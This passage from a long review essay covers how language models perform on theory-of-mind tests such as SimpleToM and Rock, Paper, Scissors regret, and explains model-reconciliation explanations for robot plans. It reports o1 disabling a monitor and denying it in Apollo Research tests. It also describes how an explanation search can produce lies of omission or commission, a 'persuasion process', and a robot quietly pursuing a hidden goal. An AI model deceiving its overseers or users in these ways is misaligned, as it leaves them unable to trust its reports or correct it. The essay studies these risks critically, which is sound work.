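| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Street and colleagues write that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, but the difference was not significant in their own statistical test. Each order had only 14 statements, which each model judged under four conditions. People and GPT-4 differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. The human figures are based on the majority answer to each statement, and a majority is usually right more often than its individual members. If anything, this makes GPT-4's overall result more impressive, because it judged statements about nested mental states roughly as well as a crowd of adults did, while GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

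### Does reasoning help?

Developers have since trained models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Two 2026 studies tested whether this improves theory of mind, and their results seem at first to conflict.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, the last with its reasoning switched on and off. All got full marks on the Sally-Anne test, and only Grok lost marks on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers then wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, because models may have seen his originals in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Claude without reasoning said Jake would believe the box contained shoes, and corrected itself only when the researchers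 asked why. On ten of the 14 altered questions, Claude earned full marks with reasoning and 70% of the marks without it.

Almost every model failed the other four questions, and the best result was half marks for GPT-5 on two of them. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase and goes out too. When Adu comes back, he will see the flower because it is in plain view. Claude wrote in its reasoning that "this is a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

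De Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because they can't picture the room. Claude's remark fits another explanation at least as well: it recognised a famous test and gave the famous answer. Figures the researchers cite from earlier work also support this second explanation. On a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, the reasoning model o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36% of the questions about characters who were not mistaken. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the others. A model that has learned to expect a mistaken character will do very well on false-belief tests and badly with people who know what is going on. The steering experiments on Mistral-7B showed a similar trade-off.

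*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four related models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench but worse in every comparison on ToMATO, which asks about conversations between characters played by language models. Results were mixed on HiToM, which has deeply nested beliefs and characters who deceive each other. More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.481 with unrestricted reasoning and 0.706 when the researchers stopped it early and made it answer.

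Multiple-choice options seemed to cause some of the errors. When Gong and colleagues removed them from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. With the options present, the model had often searched them for a justification instead of working out who believed what. The researchers conclude that long deliberation suits mathematics, where a model can check each step, but tends to amplify noise and replace correct first impressions in social reasoning.

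A simpler explanation for part of this may be that some models reached a length limit before they gave an answer. Where they could, the researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). An English token averages about four characters, so the limit would cut a response off at roughly 8,000 characters. R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

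The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Reasoning helped Claude avoid traps in short stories but brought no consistent gain on larger, more varied tests. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers already within their reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

### The mouldy crisps

Most of these tests ask directly what a character thinks, feels or intends. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, checked whether models also use this knowledge when nobody mentions it. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask three separate questions:

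1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Mary isn't aware of the mould in the can, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. The story doesn't say that she can't see the mould, so a model has to know that the can is opaque. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and cheating that nobody saw. Language models wrote 3,600 of them, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted in every respect. A model that guessed would get half the answers right.

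| Model | Awareness (% correct) | Next action (% correct) | Judgement (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's 15.3% for judgement is much worse than guessing, so it must be making a systematic mistake. It usually calls Mary's purchase unreasonable, apparently because its input mentions the mould. A child who fails the Sally-Anne test makes the same mistake, but does so without knowing what Sally believes, whereas GPT-4o can correctly report that Mary is unaware of the mould.

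In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step about what the neighbour would do. Its reasoning was that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would worry about safety, keep his distance and alert animal control. That reasoning left out whether the neighbour could see the snake.

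Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of the judgement question on three models, and no model scored above 30% with any of them, which suggests that poor wording doesn't explain the low scores. The stories themselves may be part of the problem. A two-sentence story wouldn't mention mould unless it was going to matter, so a model could reasonably expect Mary to find out. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories did about as well on actions and judgements as on awareness, but this is only limited evidence against that explanation, because the researchers had already removed the stories that their human checkers read differently.

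Specific hints help a great deal. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness raised its score to 96.9% for actions and 84.1% for judgements. The same reminder brought GPT-4o to 82.8% and only 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. But when the researchers combined the reminder with an instruction to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of, all three models tested scored above 90% on both kinds of question. So these models can use what they infer about Mary, but often don't unless something directs their attention to it.

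The failure would matter in a personal assistant. Gu and colleagues imagine one that has read complaints about a growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. Its user, a professional athlete, often eats there. If the assistant assumes he knows about the complaints, it will expect him to refuse the burger and won't warn him, even if it can pass the Sally-Anne test.

GPT-5, the newest model tested in SimpleToM, dates from August 2025, and later models may do better. But without MENTIS, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below people on Fei and Zhao's scenes, which also test whether a model can predict what a person will do next. The two tests are too different to compare directly.

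### Predicting without acting

SimpleToM concerns the step from a belief to a prediction or a judgement. A machine that deals with people must also act on its predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind tests are "broken" because they don't measure this. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap".

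Their main example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always plays the same move, such as Rock. A win earns one point and a loss costs one. The researchers measure literal theory of mind by how often a model predicts the opponent's next move. For functional theory of mind, they use regret, which is the number of points a player misses by not playing the best response:

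Regret over T rounds = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

Here r is what the player scored in a round and r* is what the best response would have scored. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, the best response is Paper, which scores one point a round. A player who chooses evenly among the three moves wins as often as she loses and averages zero, so her regret is one point a round.

Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 points a round, almost exactly what it would have been if the model had ignored the opponent. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have cut its regret to 0.05. Mixtral, the best model in this first experiment, had a regret of 0.54, while a simple program that kept a table of past moves and results had a regret of 0.08.

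One reply, from game theory, is that playing the three moves evenly is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, since nobody can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against a perfect player. But language models mostly deal with people, who are not perfect players and usually want an assistant to adapt to them. The researchers also concede that literal theory of mind is enough when a person only wants insight and will make the decision herself, as when a negotiator asks how the other side will probably see an offer.

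This failure may not have much to do with theory of mind. In a further experiment, the researchers told Llama-3 70B what its opponent was about to play, and it still had a regret of 0.24. It had nothing left to infer about the opponent, so its difficulty was in using what it had been told to choose a move. Success does not require theory of mind in the sense of attributing mental states, either. The program with the table beat all of these models without representing what its opponent believes or wants. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves. Testing whether a model uses what it infers about minds would require partners whose actions depend on their beliefs. The researchers recommend some games of this kind, including Hanabi, in which players can see everyone's cards except their own.

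A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a regret of only 0.07 against opponents who never varied their move, slightly better than the program with the table, yet it predicted just 64% of their moves. The model's regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent who reacted to its earlier moves. A model can therefore be good at predicting an opponent's moves but bad at choosing its own, or the reverse, so a test of one ability is a poor guide to the other.

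### Whether a low score is reassuring

Low scores don't guarantee that a model is harmless, even though high scores don't guarantee that it will use what it infers. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) comes close to treating low scores as a sign of harmlessness. Aoshima and Akiyama start from tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o1 sometimes disabled a monitoring mechanism that conflicted with its task and then denied knowing anything about it. Developers can train a model not to repeat a particular deception, but if the deception comes from something more general inside the model, it may reappear in another form. They therefore argue that developers should measure theory of mind as part of safety testing, including whether a model can take the perspective of someone who is being deceived.

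Aoshima and Akiyama tested eleven small open models released in 2023 and 2024. The models were fairly good at following a story and worse at questions about false beliefs, where every average score was below 0.6 and guessing would give 0.5. The researchers could compare five models before and after additional training, such as training to follow instructions. This training improved comprehension in all five but made them all worse at predicting what the victim of a deception would do. Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that none of the models shows the abilities needed for strategic deception.

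That conclusion is too strong, because all of Aoshima and Akiyama's false-belief questions came from SimpleToM and asked what a character would do next, not what the character knew. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, scored about 0.3 on these questions. Gu and colleagues also found it poor at predicting actions (38.5%), but it was right 88% of the time when they asked it directly whether characters were aware of the hidden fact. Aoshima and Akiyama's results are therefore a useful partial replication of SimpleToM, but they don't show that the models can't tell what a victim believes.

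The example of o1 is more worrying. In SimpleToM it got 98.6% of the awareness questions right, but only 58.8% of the predictions and 32.5% of the judgements. Anyone who judged its social ability by the last two scores would have underestimated it, since o1 had misled its evaluators in Apollo's tests. Tests in which a model has to change somebody's beliefs measure the risk of deception more directly. A high score would not show whether a model is dangerous either, because it could use the same ability to deceive people or to correct their mistakes.

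### What the gap means for the claim

We can't expect the benefits or harms that people attribute to theory of mind just because a model names a belief correctly. The athlete's assistant would not protect him if it didn't use the belief it had named, and a model that ignored its victim's beliefs would be bad at manipulation.

But the gap hinders the benefits more than it hinders deliberate misuse. GPT-4o's score on SimpleToM's judgement questions rose from 15.3% to 86.7% when the prompt told it to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of, without any reminder. Someone who wants to use a model to manipulate people can add such an instruction, because he already knows whose beliefs matter and why. The athlete wouldn't know to add one, because he doesn't know there is anything the model should warn him about.

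Designers can build the instruction in, and MENTIS does something similar by making a model write down what each person knows before it chooses an action. This requires extra computation on every request, including the many where nobody's beliefs matter, and the instruction has only been shown to work on stories in which somebody is always unaware of something. If applied to every request, it might lead a model to treat people as unaware when they aren't, as o1-preview did with characters who were not mistaken.

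Researchers should therefore use different prompts to test for benefits and harms. They should give an assistant ordinary requests with no hints to find out whether it will be considerate, and the best hints they can think of to find out how well it could manipulate someone.

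## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's picture of the machine

The explanation a person needs depends on what she already believes, so explaining is an obvious use for theory of mind. One well-developed method assumes that a machine's behaviour puzzles people when they have a false belief about the machine. Like Sally, the user has a false belief, but hers is about a robot rather than a marble. The machine explains its behaviour by telling her what she has missed.

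The method comes from computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2019) complains that AI's most famous successes worked either far from people, like the Mars rovers, or against them, like the chess computer Deep Blue. He argues that a machine that works with people has to estimate both what they want and can do (a user model) and what they think the machine wants and can do. The second estimate, of the user's picture of the machine, matters most for explanation.

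### Two models and a correction

Earlier planning programs justified a plan using their own model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this a soliloquy in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Such an explanation may help an engineer who knows the model, but other people will judge the plan by what they believe about the machine.

A model in this sense is a written description of a task. It contains the starting situation, the goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (what must be true before the machine can take it) and effects (what it changes). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and the best plan is the one with the lowest total cost.

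Let Mᴿ be the machine's model and Mᴴ the user's picture of it. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, or infinity if the plan doesn't reach the goal in that model. C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The need for an explanation arises when the machine's plan, π\*, is the best one in its own model but not in the user's picture:

C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ), but C(π\*, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ)

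An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the user's picture into a new one, M′. It is complete if:

C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′)

An explanation is complete when the user can no longer think of a better plan than the machine's. The preferred explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections. Each correction may add to the user's model only what the machine's own model, Mᴿ, contains, and remove only what Mᴿ lacks. Chakraborti and colleagues call this process model reconciliation.

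They require an explanation to show that the plan is the best one, not just that it works, because people who ask usually want to know why the machine did this instead of something else. Someone who learns only that a detour leads to the right place will still wonder why the machine didn't take the direct route.

### A robot that has to tuck its arm

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone directing the robot may well not know this. Suppose she wants it to carry a block to another place. She expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down, but the robot also tucks in its arm before moving.

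Her picture differs from the robot's model in three ways. She doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a crouch (a lowered torso), or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The robot can correct or leave each difference, so there are eight possible pictures. If every action is weighted equally, they give the following results.

| What the robot has corrected | Shortest plan in the user's picture | The robot's four-action plan |
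|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 actions | Works, but is too long |
| Moving needs a tucked arm | 4 actions | Best |
| Moving needs a crouch | 4 actions | Doesn't work |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 actions | Works, but is too long |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a crouch | 5 actions | Doesn't work |
| Moving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 actions | Best |
| Moving needs a crouch; tucking lowers the torso | 4 actions | Best, tied with crouching instead of tucking |
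| All three | 4 actions | Best |

The program starts from the user's current picture, in the first row. It tries single corrections, then pairs and so on, until it reaches a picture in which the robot's plan is the best. Here it can stop after one correction, which is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. The user now understands the extra action without having to be told about the robot's torso.

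This search gets slow because the program has to solve a new planning problem for each picture to find out which plan the user would consider best, and each additional difference doubles the number of pictures. Chakraborti and colleagues save time by first trying corrections to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the user expects. In their tests on block-stacking puzzles, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

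The share of differences the program has to correct depends on the task. In another set of block puzzles with ten differences, it had to correct only two or three. In delivery problems with five differences, it had to correct four or all five.

### When the short explanation stops working

Suppose the user later reads in the manual that the robot has to crouch before it moves. Her picture now matches the fifth row. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she thinks the robot should tuck its arm, crouch and then move. The plan that made sense to her before now looks impossible, although everything she has learned is true.

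Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, that no further true correction can undo. For Fetch, they suggest telling the user that moving requires a crouch and that tucking lowers the torso. As the table shows, the plan is then the best one whether or not she also learns about the tucked arm. The explanation in the sixth row is also monotonic, and it may be the better choice because it keeps the original explanation and adds one fact. A user given the explanation in the seventh row could still ask why the robot didn't simply crouch.

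To find such an explanation, the program starts instead with the robot's full model and leaves out as many corrections as it can while the plan remains the best one throughout. On the block puzzles, this gave explanations with three to five corrections. The search took five to eighteen minutes, compared with about two minutes at most for the shortest explanations.

The extra corrections are more useful to a colleague who works with the robot every day than to a visitor who watches it once. The visitor will probably never read the manual, but the colleague will keep learning about the robot, and any gap in an early explanation could make the robot seem inconsistent later.

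### Doing what the user expects

A machine can also avoid the need for an explanation by changing its plan to fit the user's picture of it, an approach called explicable planning. The machine looks for a plan that achieves the goal in its own model and is as close as possible to optimal in the user's model.

Fetch can hardly follow the plan the user expects, since doing so could make it fall over. Kambhampati describes a case in which a robot can follow the expected plan, but only with a lot of effort. A rescue robot finds debris on the shortest route through a building, while its commander, who is outside, believes the route is clear. The robot can take a detour and report the debris, or remove the debris and take the route the commander expects.

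*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), gives a rough idea of the trade-off between plan cost and explanation. In a simulated rescue task, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that matched people's expectations needed none but had an average cost of 16. These averages don't all come from the same maps, so the plans that matched expectations may not have three times the cost of the best plans.

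Acting as expected has another disadvantage, which plan costs don't capture. If the robot climbs over rubble without comment, the commander still believes the corridor is clear and may send somebody else down it.

### Testing explanations on people

The 2018 study also tested whether people explain plans in this way and understand such explanations. In the first part, 22 students played a robot inside a damaged building and explained 12 plans to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's inaccurate map. Twelve students had to show that each plan worked and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the minimal ones that the algorithm looks for.

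This suggests that people naturally give minimal explanations when they have a reason to be brief. But participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the costs of different routes or argued against a specific alternative they thought the teammate would have in mind.

In the second part, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's plan on their outdated map and had to judge whether it was the best plan or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also skip a map without penalty. The robot's explanations contained all the differences, the minimal set, or only the differences that concerned actions in its plan. The last kind sometimes showed that the plan would work without showing that it was the best.

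Chakraborti and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of people who asked for an explanation could judge the plan correctly. They could also tell when an explanation left open whether a better plan existed. Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan matched their map, though still about a third of the time. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

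The results are good evidence that people can draw the right conclusions from true corrections, although there was no comparison group without explanations. They don't show that the increase in trust was justified. Every correction was true and every plan worked. Participants couldn't see the building, so they couldn't have told from the explanations if the robot had invented the rubble.

### The same search can produce lies

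Chakraborti and colleagues warned in 2017 that false corrections can make an explanation complete, just as true ones can. An explanation is complete if the user can't think of a better plan than the machine's. Only the separate condition that corrections must match the machine's own model prevents dishonest explanations.

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give an example of what happens when the user's picture has not been corrected. A supervisor outside a partly collapsed building asks a robot inside for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route through the pump room. The supervisor, whose original blueprint shows a direct way from the engine room, asks why the robot isn't taking it.

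The shortest true explanation has two corrections, because the supervisor has to know about rubble in two places. The robot could instead falsely say that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either lie rules out the direct routes with a single correction, so it is a better explanation than the truth by the method's standard of brevity.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first a lie of omission, because the robot denies something that its model contains, and the second a lie of commission, because the robot makes something up. Making things up requires a much larger search. An honest program chooses among the differences between the two models, so ten differences give about a thousand candidate pictures. A program that may add or remove anything has to consider every combination of facts from both models. With 50 facts in each, there could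 be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The larger search gives people only limited protection, because denying facts is much easier than inventing them, and a program could also produce plausible inventions in other ways, such as with the automatic storytelling techniques that Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing.

In the pool example, the lies support a good plan. But once the machine's model no longer restricts what the robot may say, the plan doesn't have to be good. Model reconciliation uses the machine's model, the user's picture and the plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's "persuasion process" uses only the user's picture and the plan. It searches for a picture in which the plan seems best, whether or not it is, so it could be used to sell someone an unnecessary repair.

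### What people say they would accept

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 online workers about similar cases. The workers imagined a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. Of these workers, 49 considered a team of two humans, 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate, and 48 imagined dealing with a robot themselves.

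In one case, a team member could explain a detour by listing all the rubble or by falsely saying that a door was blocked. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, and approval was highest, at about 60%, among those who would be lying to a robot. When participants had to suppose that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell if the teammate was a human but not if it was a robot.

The 60% is easy to misread as approval of robots that lie to people. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) quotes the researchers' summary that participants were open to deception "especially for a robotic teammate", a phrase that doesn't make clear that the robot was the one deceived. When a human was misled, participants judged a robot deceiver much as they judged a human one. Across all the cases, they tended to be either clearly for or clearly against deception.

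Even the approval participants did express is weak evidence. Nobody in the survey was actually deceived, and each statement included a justification, for example that the untrue information "achieves greater teaming performance". People might answer differently if the statements mentioned what could go wrong.

Another answer is more relevant to explainable AI. Participants considered the explanation that the two halves of the building were no longer connected on the upper side, which was true but had played no part in the planning. More than half approved of a human giving this explanation, and only 15% objected. Support was about ten points higher when a robot gave it. Most participants therefore accepted an explanation that was true of the building but not faithful to how the planner had reached its decision.

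Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare machines that lie for a good cause with doctors who keep bad news from patients. Support for that practice has declined, and courts have been strict about consent. In the British case of Chester v Afshar, a surgeon was found at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Patients also enter a relationship with understood roles and the aim of restoring their independence, but people who work with a robot have no such understanding. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either leave deception out or get people's consent beforehand.

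### Who could check the machine's honesty

Designers can reply that honesty is easy to impose, and this is a good reply for a planner of this kind. Chakraborti and Kambhampati themselves stress that somebody has to program these lies deliberately. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that never contradicts its own beliefs, and notes that it is unclear how to ascribe beliefs to many AI systems. But a planner's beliefs about its task are written down in Mᴿ. Honesty is a rule about which corrections the search may try, and an engineer can check the code for that rule.

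The user needs an explanation because she doesn't know the machine's model, so she can't check the explanation against it. A successful lie also leaves her with a consistent picture of the machine. An independent inspector could compare the machine's explanations with its model, but only if the manufacturer kept records of both and the recorded model was the one that produced the plan. The manufacturer may not want to help. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) expect commercial devices to have built-in tendencies to maximise their makers' profits, which can conflict with what customers expect of them.

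Checking that a machine's statements are true does not rule out deception. In the pool example, the robot's true explanation doesn't mention that a wall has collapsed and opened up another path. When the supervisor notices this later, the robot has to add that the new path is blocked too. Chakraborti and Kambhampati claim that deception has to be programmed, except for such omissions, which follow from keeping explanations short. There may also be several true explanations of the same length, and a machine could choose the one the user will like best.

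A machine can even deceive someone without explaining anything. In a hypothetical case from Chakraborti and Kambhampati, the robot climbs over the rubble along the expected route and then stays by the pool, which was its real goal. The supervisor has no reason to ask a question, because the best plan for that goal is also the best plan for the goal he gave it.

An honesty rule also can't guarantee that the machine's reports are true. A robot with a faulty sensor may follow the rule and still report rubble that isn't there.

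### Beyond planners with written models

The original method assumes that the machine knows the user's picture exactly and that the user is as good at planning as the machine. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes ways to relax both assumptions. A machine that is unsure what the user believes can look for one explanation that works for several possible pictures. It can also learn from her questions. If she asks why the robot didn't go through the engine room, she probably thinks that route is open. For users who can't compare every alternative, the machine can explain the plan using a simplified model.

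Another version learns from people's reactions which pieces of information make an action seem reasonable to them, without representing their picture of the machine. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that its explanations may satisfy users without being true. This risk is smaller if the system can choose only among facts in its own model, because it can then be selective but can't invent anything.

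Requiring the plan to be the best one is also too strict for many machines. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies model reconciliation to systems that combine separate decisions with continuous change, such as a vehicle that chooses a route while its battery drains. Finding the best plan for such systems is undecidable, meaning no program can do it in every case. The paper also questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

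*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the user's picture to be known or the plan to be optimal. A language model reads the user's request together with the robot's records and predicts where the two differ. For instance, the user may not realise that an object she mentioned is missing from the robot's records. This is practical because few people who need a robot's help want to describe everything they believe about it first. But the language model has to guess what the user doesn't know, and in SimpleToM such models often failed to use knowledge of what a person doesn't know.

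Machines that learn their behaviour are harder to explain, because they may have no model in terms that people understand. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) proposes building a small part of such a model whenever a user asks a question. The user supplies a list of concepts, and the system has a classifier for each one that detects whether it applies in a given situation.

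Suppose a user asks why a robot didn't drive through a doorway, and her concepts include "arm tucked" and "light on". The system simulates driving through the doorway in many situations. If the robot sometimes gets through in the dark, the light isn't necessary. If it gets through only with its arm tucked, and its arm is out now, the untucked arm is probably the reason. The system gives this explanation a probability, because it can run only a limited number of trials and its classifiers make mistakes. If none of her concepts fits, it can show her situations in which the action works and ask what is different about them. Sreedharan and colleagues know of no general way to teach users a new concept.

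This greatly extends the method, but it limits what an honesty check can establish. An inspector can compare a written planner's explanation with the model that produced the plan. With a neural network, the inspector can repeat the trials and confirm that the robot would have got stuck in the doorway, but this wouldn't show that the network avoided the doorway for that reason. The explanation could be true without being faithful to how the network chose the route.

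## Explanations that adapt to the listener, and whether they are true

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a household robot that heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator when its user asks for a cold fizzy drink. If she thinks there is a cold drink in the refrigerator, the robot needs to tell her that her brother drank it this morning. If she is wondering how a drink from a warm pantry can be cold, it needs to say that it will add ice.

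Model reconciliation is one way to choose between these answers. Other researchers have built systems that estimate what the user knows from her questions and learn from experience which explanations help her. These systems have some measured benefits, but researchers have rarely tested whether the explanations accurately describe how the machine reached its decision.

### Recognising a blurred photograph

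*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) builds its system around a guessing game. The user sees a blurred photograph of a person and must work out, for example, whether the person is walking or running. The machine has the sharp original and has already identified the body parts and the action in it. The user picks questions from a list, such as where the left arm is, and the machine answers by sharpening a small circle of the photograph, called a bubble.

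X-ToM involves three descriptions of a photograph, each of them a diagram of body parts and how they fit together:

- the machine's own reading of the photograph
- the user model, which is the machine's estimate of what the user has recognised so far
- the user's picture of the machine, which is what she thinks it can detect

The machine chooses its hints using its own reading and its model of the user. In a second round, the user looks at sharp photographs and predicts what the machine would detect in them, and the researchers use her predictions to estimate how she understands the machine.

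The user model starts out empty. When the user asks a question, the machine updates the model with Bayes' rule:

Pr(U | h, q) ∝ Pr(q | h, U) × Pr(h | U) × Pr(U)

U is a possible state of the user's knowledge, q is her latest question and h is the series of hints so far. (The formula omits the task, which stays the same throughout a game.) The machine treats all states as equally likely at the start and estimates the other two factors from the questions and hints in many earlier games. In an invented example, players who haven't found the left leg ask about it 30% of the time, and players who have found it ask 5% of the time. If the user asks about the leg, the probability that she hasn't found it rises from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

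Next the machine chooses a bubble, deciding which body part to show, how large and sharp to make the circle, and whether to add something new or elaborate on an earlier hint. It also decides which kind of evidence to show, because it detects body parts in three ways. It can recognise a leg directly, put together an upper body from two arms and a torso, or infer a leg from the outline of the lower body.

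X-ToM learns to make these choices by reinforcement learning. After each bubble, the user attempts the task and rates her confidence and her satisfaction with the hints from 1 to 5. The reward after i bubbles is:

reward = (1/i) × e^(s × c × f / C)

Here, s is 1 if the user's answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, c is her confidence, f is her satisfaction, and C is a penalty that grows with every bubble. Confidence and satisfaction raise the reward when her answer is right and lower it when her answer is wrong, so the machine is not rewarded for making people happy with their mistakes.

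But a right answer here is one about the photograph, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the user understands the machine or whether a bubble shows what the machine relied on. The bubbles are connected to the machine's reasoning only because each must come from its own reading of the photograph, much as an honest planner may only state corrections that its own model contains.

### What the user model added

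Akula and colleagues trained X-ToM on online workers and then tested it in 500 new games. They did the same with a version that had no user model. In another 100 games, three graduate students chose the bubbles.

| Who chose the hints | Correct answers | Average number of hints | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 81.3% | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| X-ToM without the user model | 77.1% | 28 | 0.42 |
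| Graduate students | 78.9% | 6 | 0.62 |

Players recognised the photographs about equally often with and without the user model, but needed far fewer hints with it. This is good evidence that estimating what a person has already recognised makes explanations more efficient.

The students agreed on one set of bubbles for each photograph and task, so their hints didn't adapt to individual players, yet players needed only six. The version without a user model may therefore have lacked general information about which body parts reveal an action, as well as information about the particular player. The students' hints still earned less reward than X-ToM's, probably because players were less confident or less satisfied.

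### Expecting success and expecting failure

The researchers' main aim was to increase justified trust, not efficiency. They measure this trust in two parts. Justified positive trust is the share of the machine's successes that the user expected to be successes, and justified negative trust is the share of its failures that she expected to be failures. If a machine labels 20 photographs and gets 15 right, the first is measured over those 15 and the second over the other 5.

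| User | Successes she expected | Failures she expected | Justified positive trust | Justified negative trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts it | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Never trusts it | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Knows its weaknesses | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |

The user who always trusts the machine predicts 15 of the 20 results correctly, and the user who knows its weaknesses predicts 16. A single overall score would hardly distinguish them, although only one of them would catch most of the machine's errors. (In X-ToM the researchers count body parts instead of photographs, and count separately for each way of detecting them.)

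Akula and colleagues measured justified trust among 120 students who had no background in computer vision. One group used X-ToM, another saw only the machine's answers, and a third saw the answers with saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Both kinds of justified trust were significantly higher with X-ToM. Saliency maps did no better than the answers alone, perhaps because they show where the evidence is but not how the machine combined it.

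This experiment doesn't show that the user model made the difference. No group used X-ToM without the user model, and the X-ToM group also had a conversation and saw the machine's different ways of detecting body parts. The number of hints is cleaner evidence for the user model, but it measures how quickly people recognise a photograph, not how well they understand the machine.

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, made the missing comparison, using a new kind of explanation for networks that classify images. A "fault-line" is the smallest set of recognisable features that would have to change for the network to give a specific different answer. For example, the network would call a certain goat a sheep if the animal had wool and no beard or horns. The system is supposed to choose the most useful alternative for each user. If the network labels a picture "woman", the system should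 show how a woman differs from a deer to a user who doubts that the network can recognise people at all, and how a woman differs from a man to a user who already accepts that it can.

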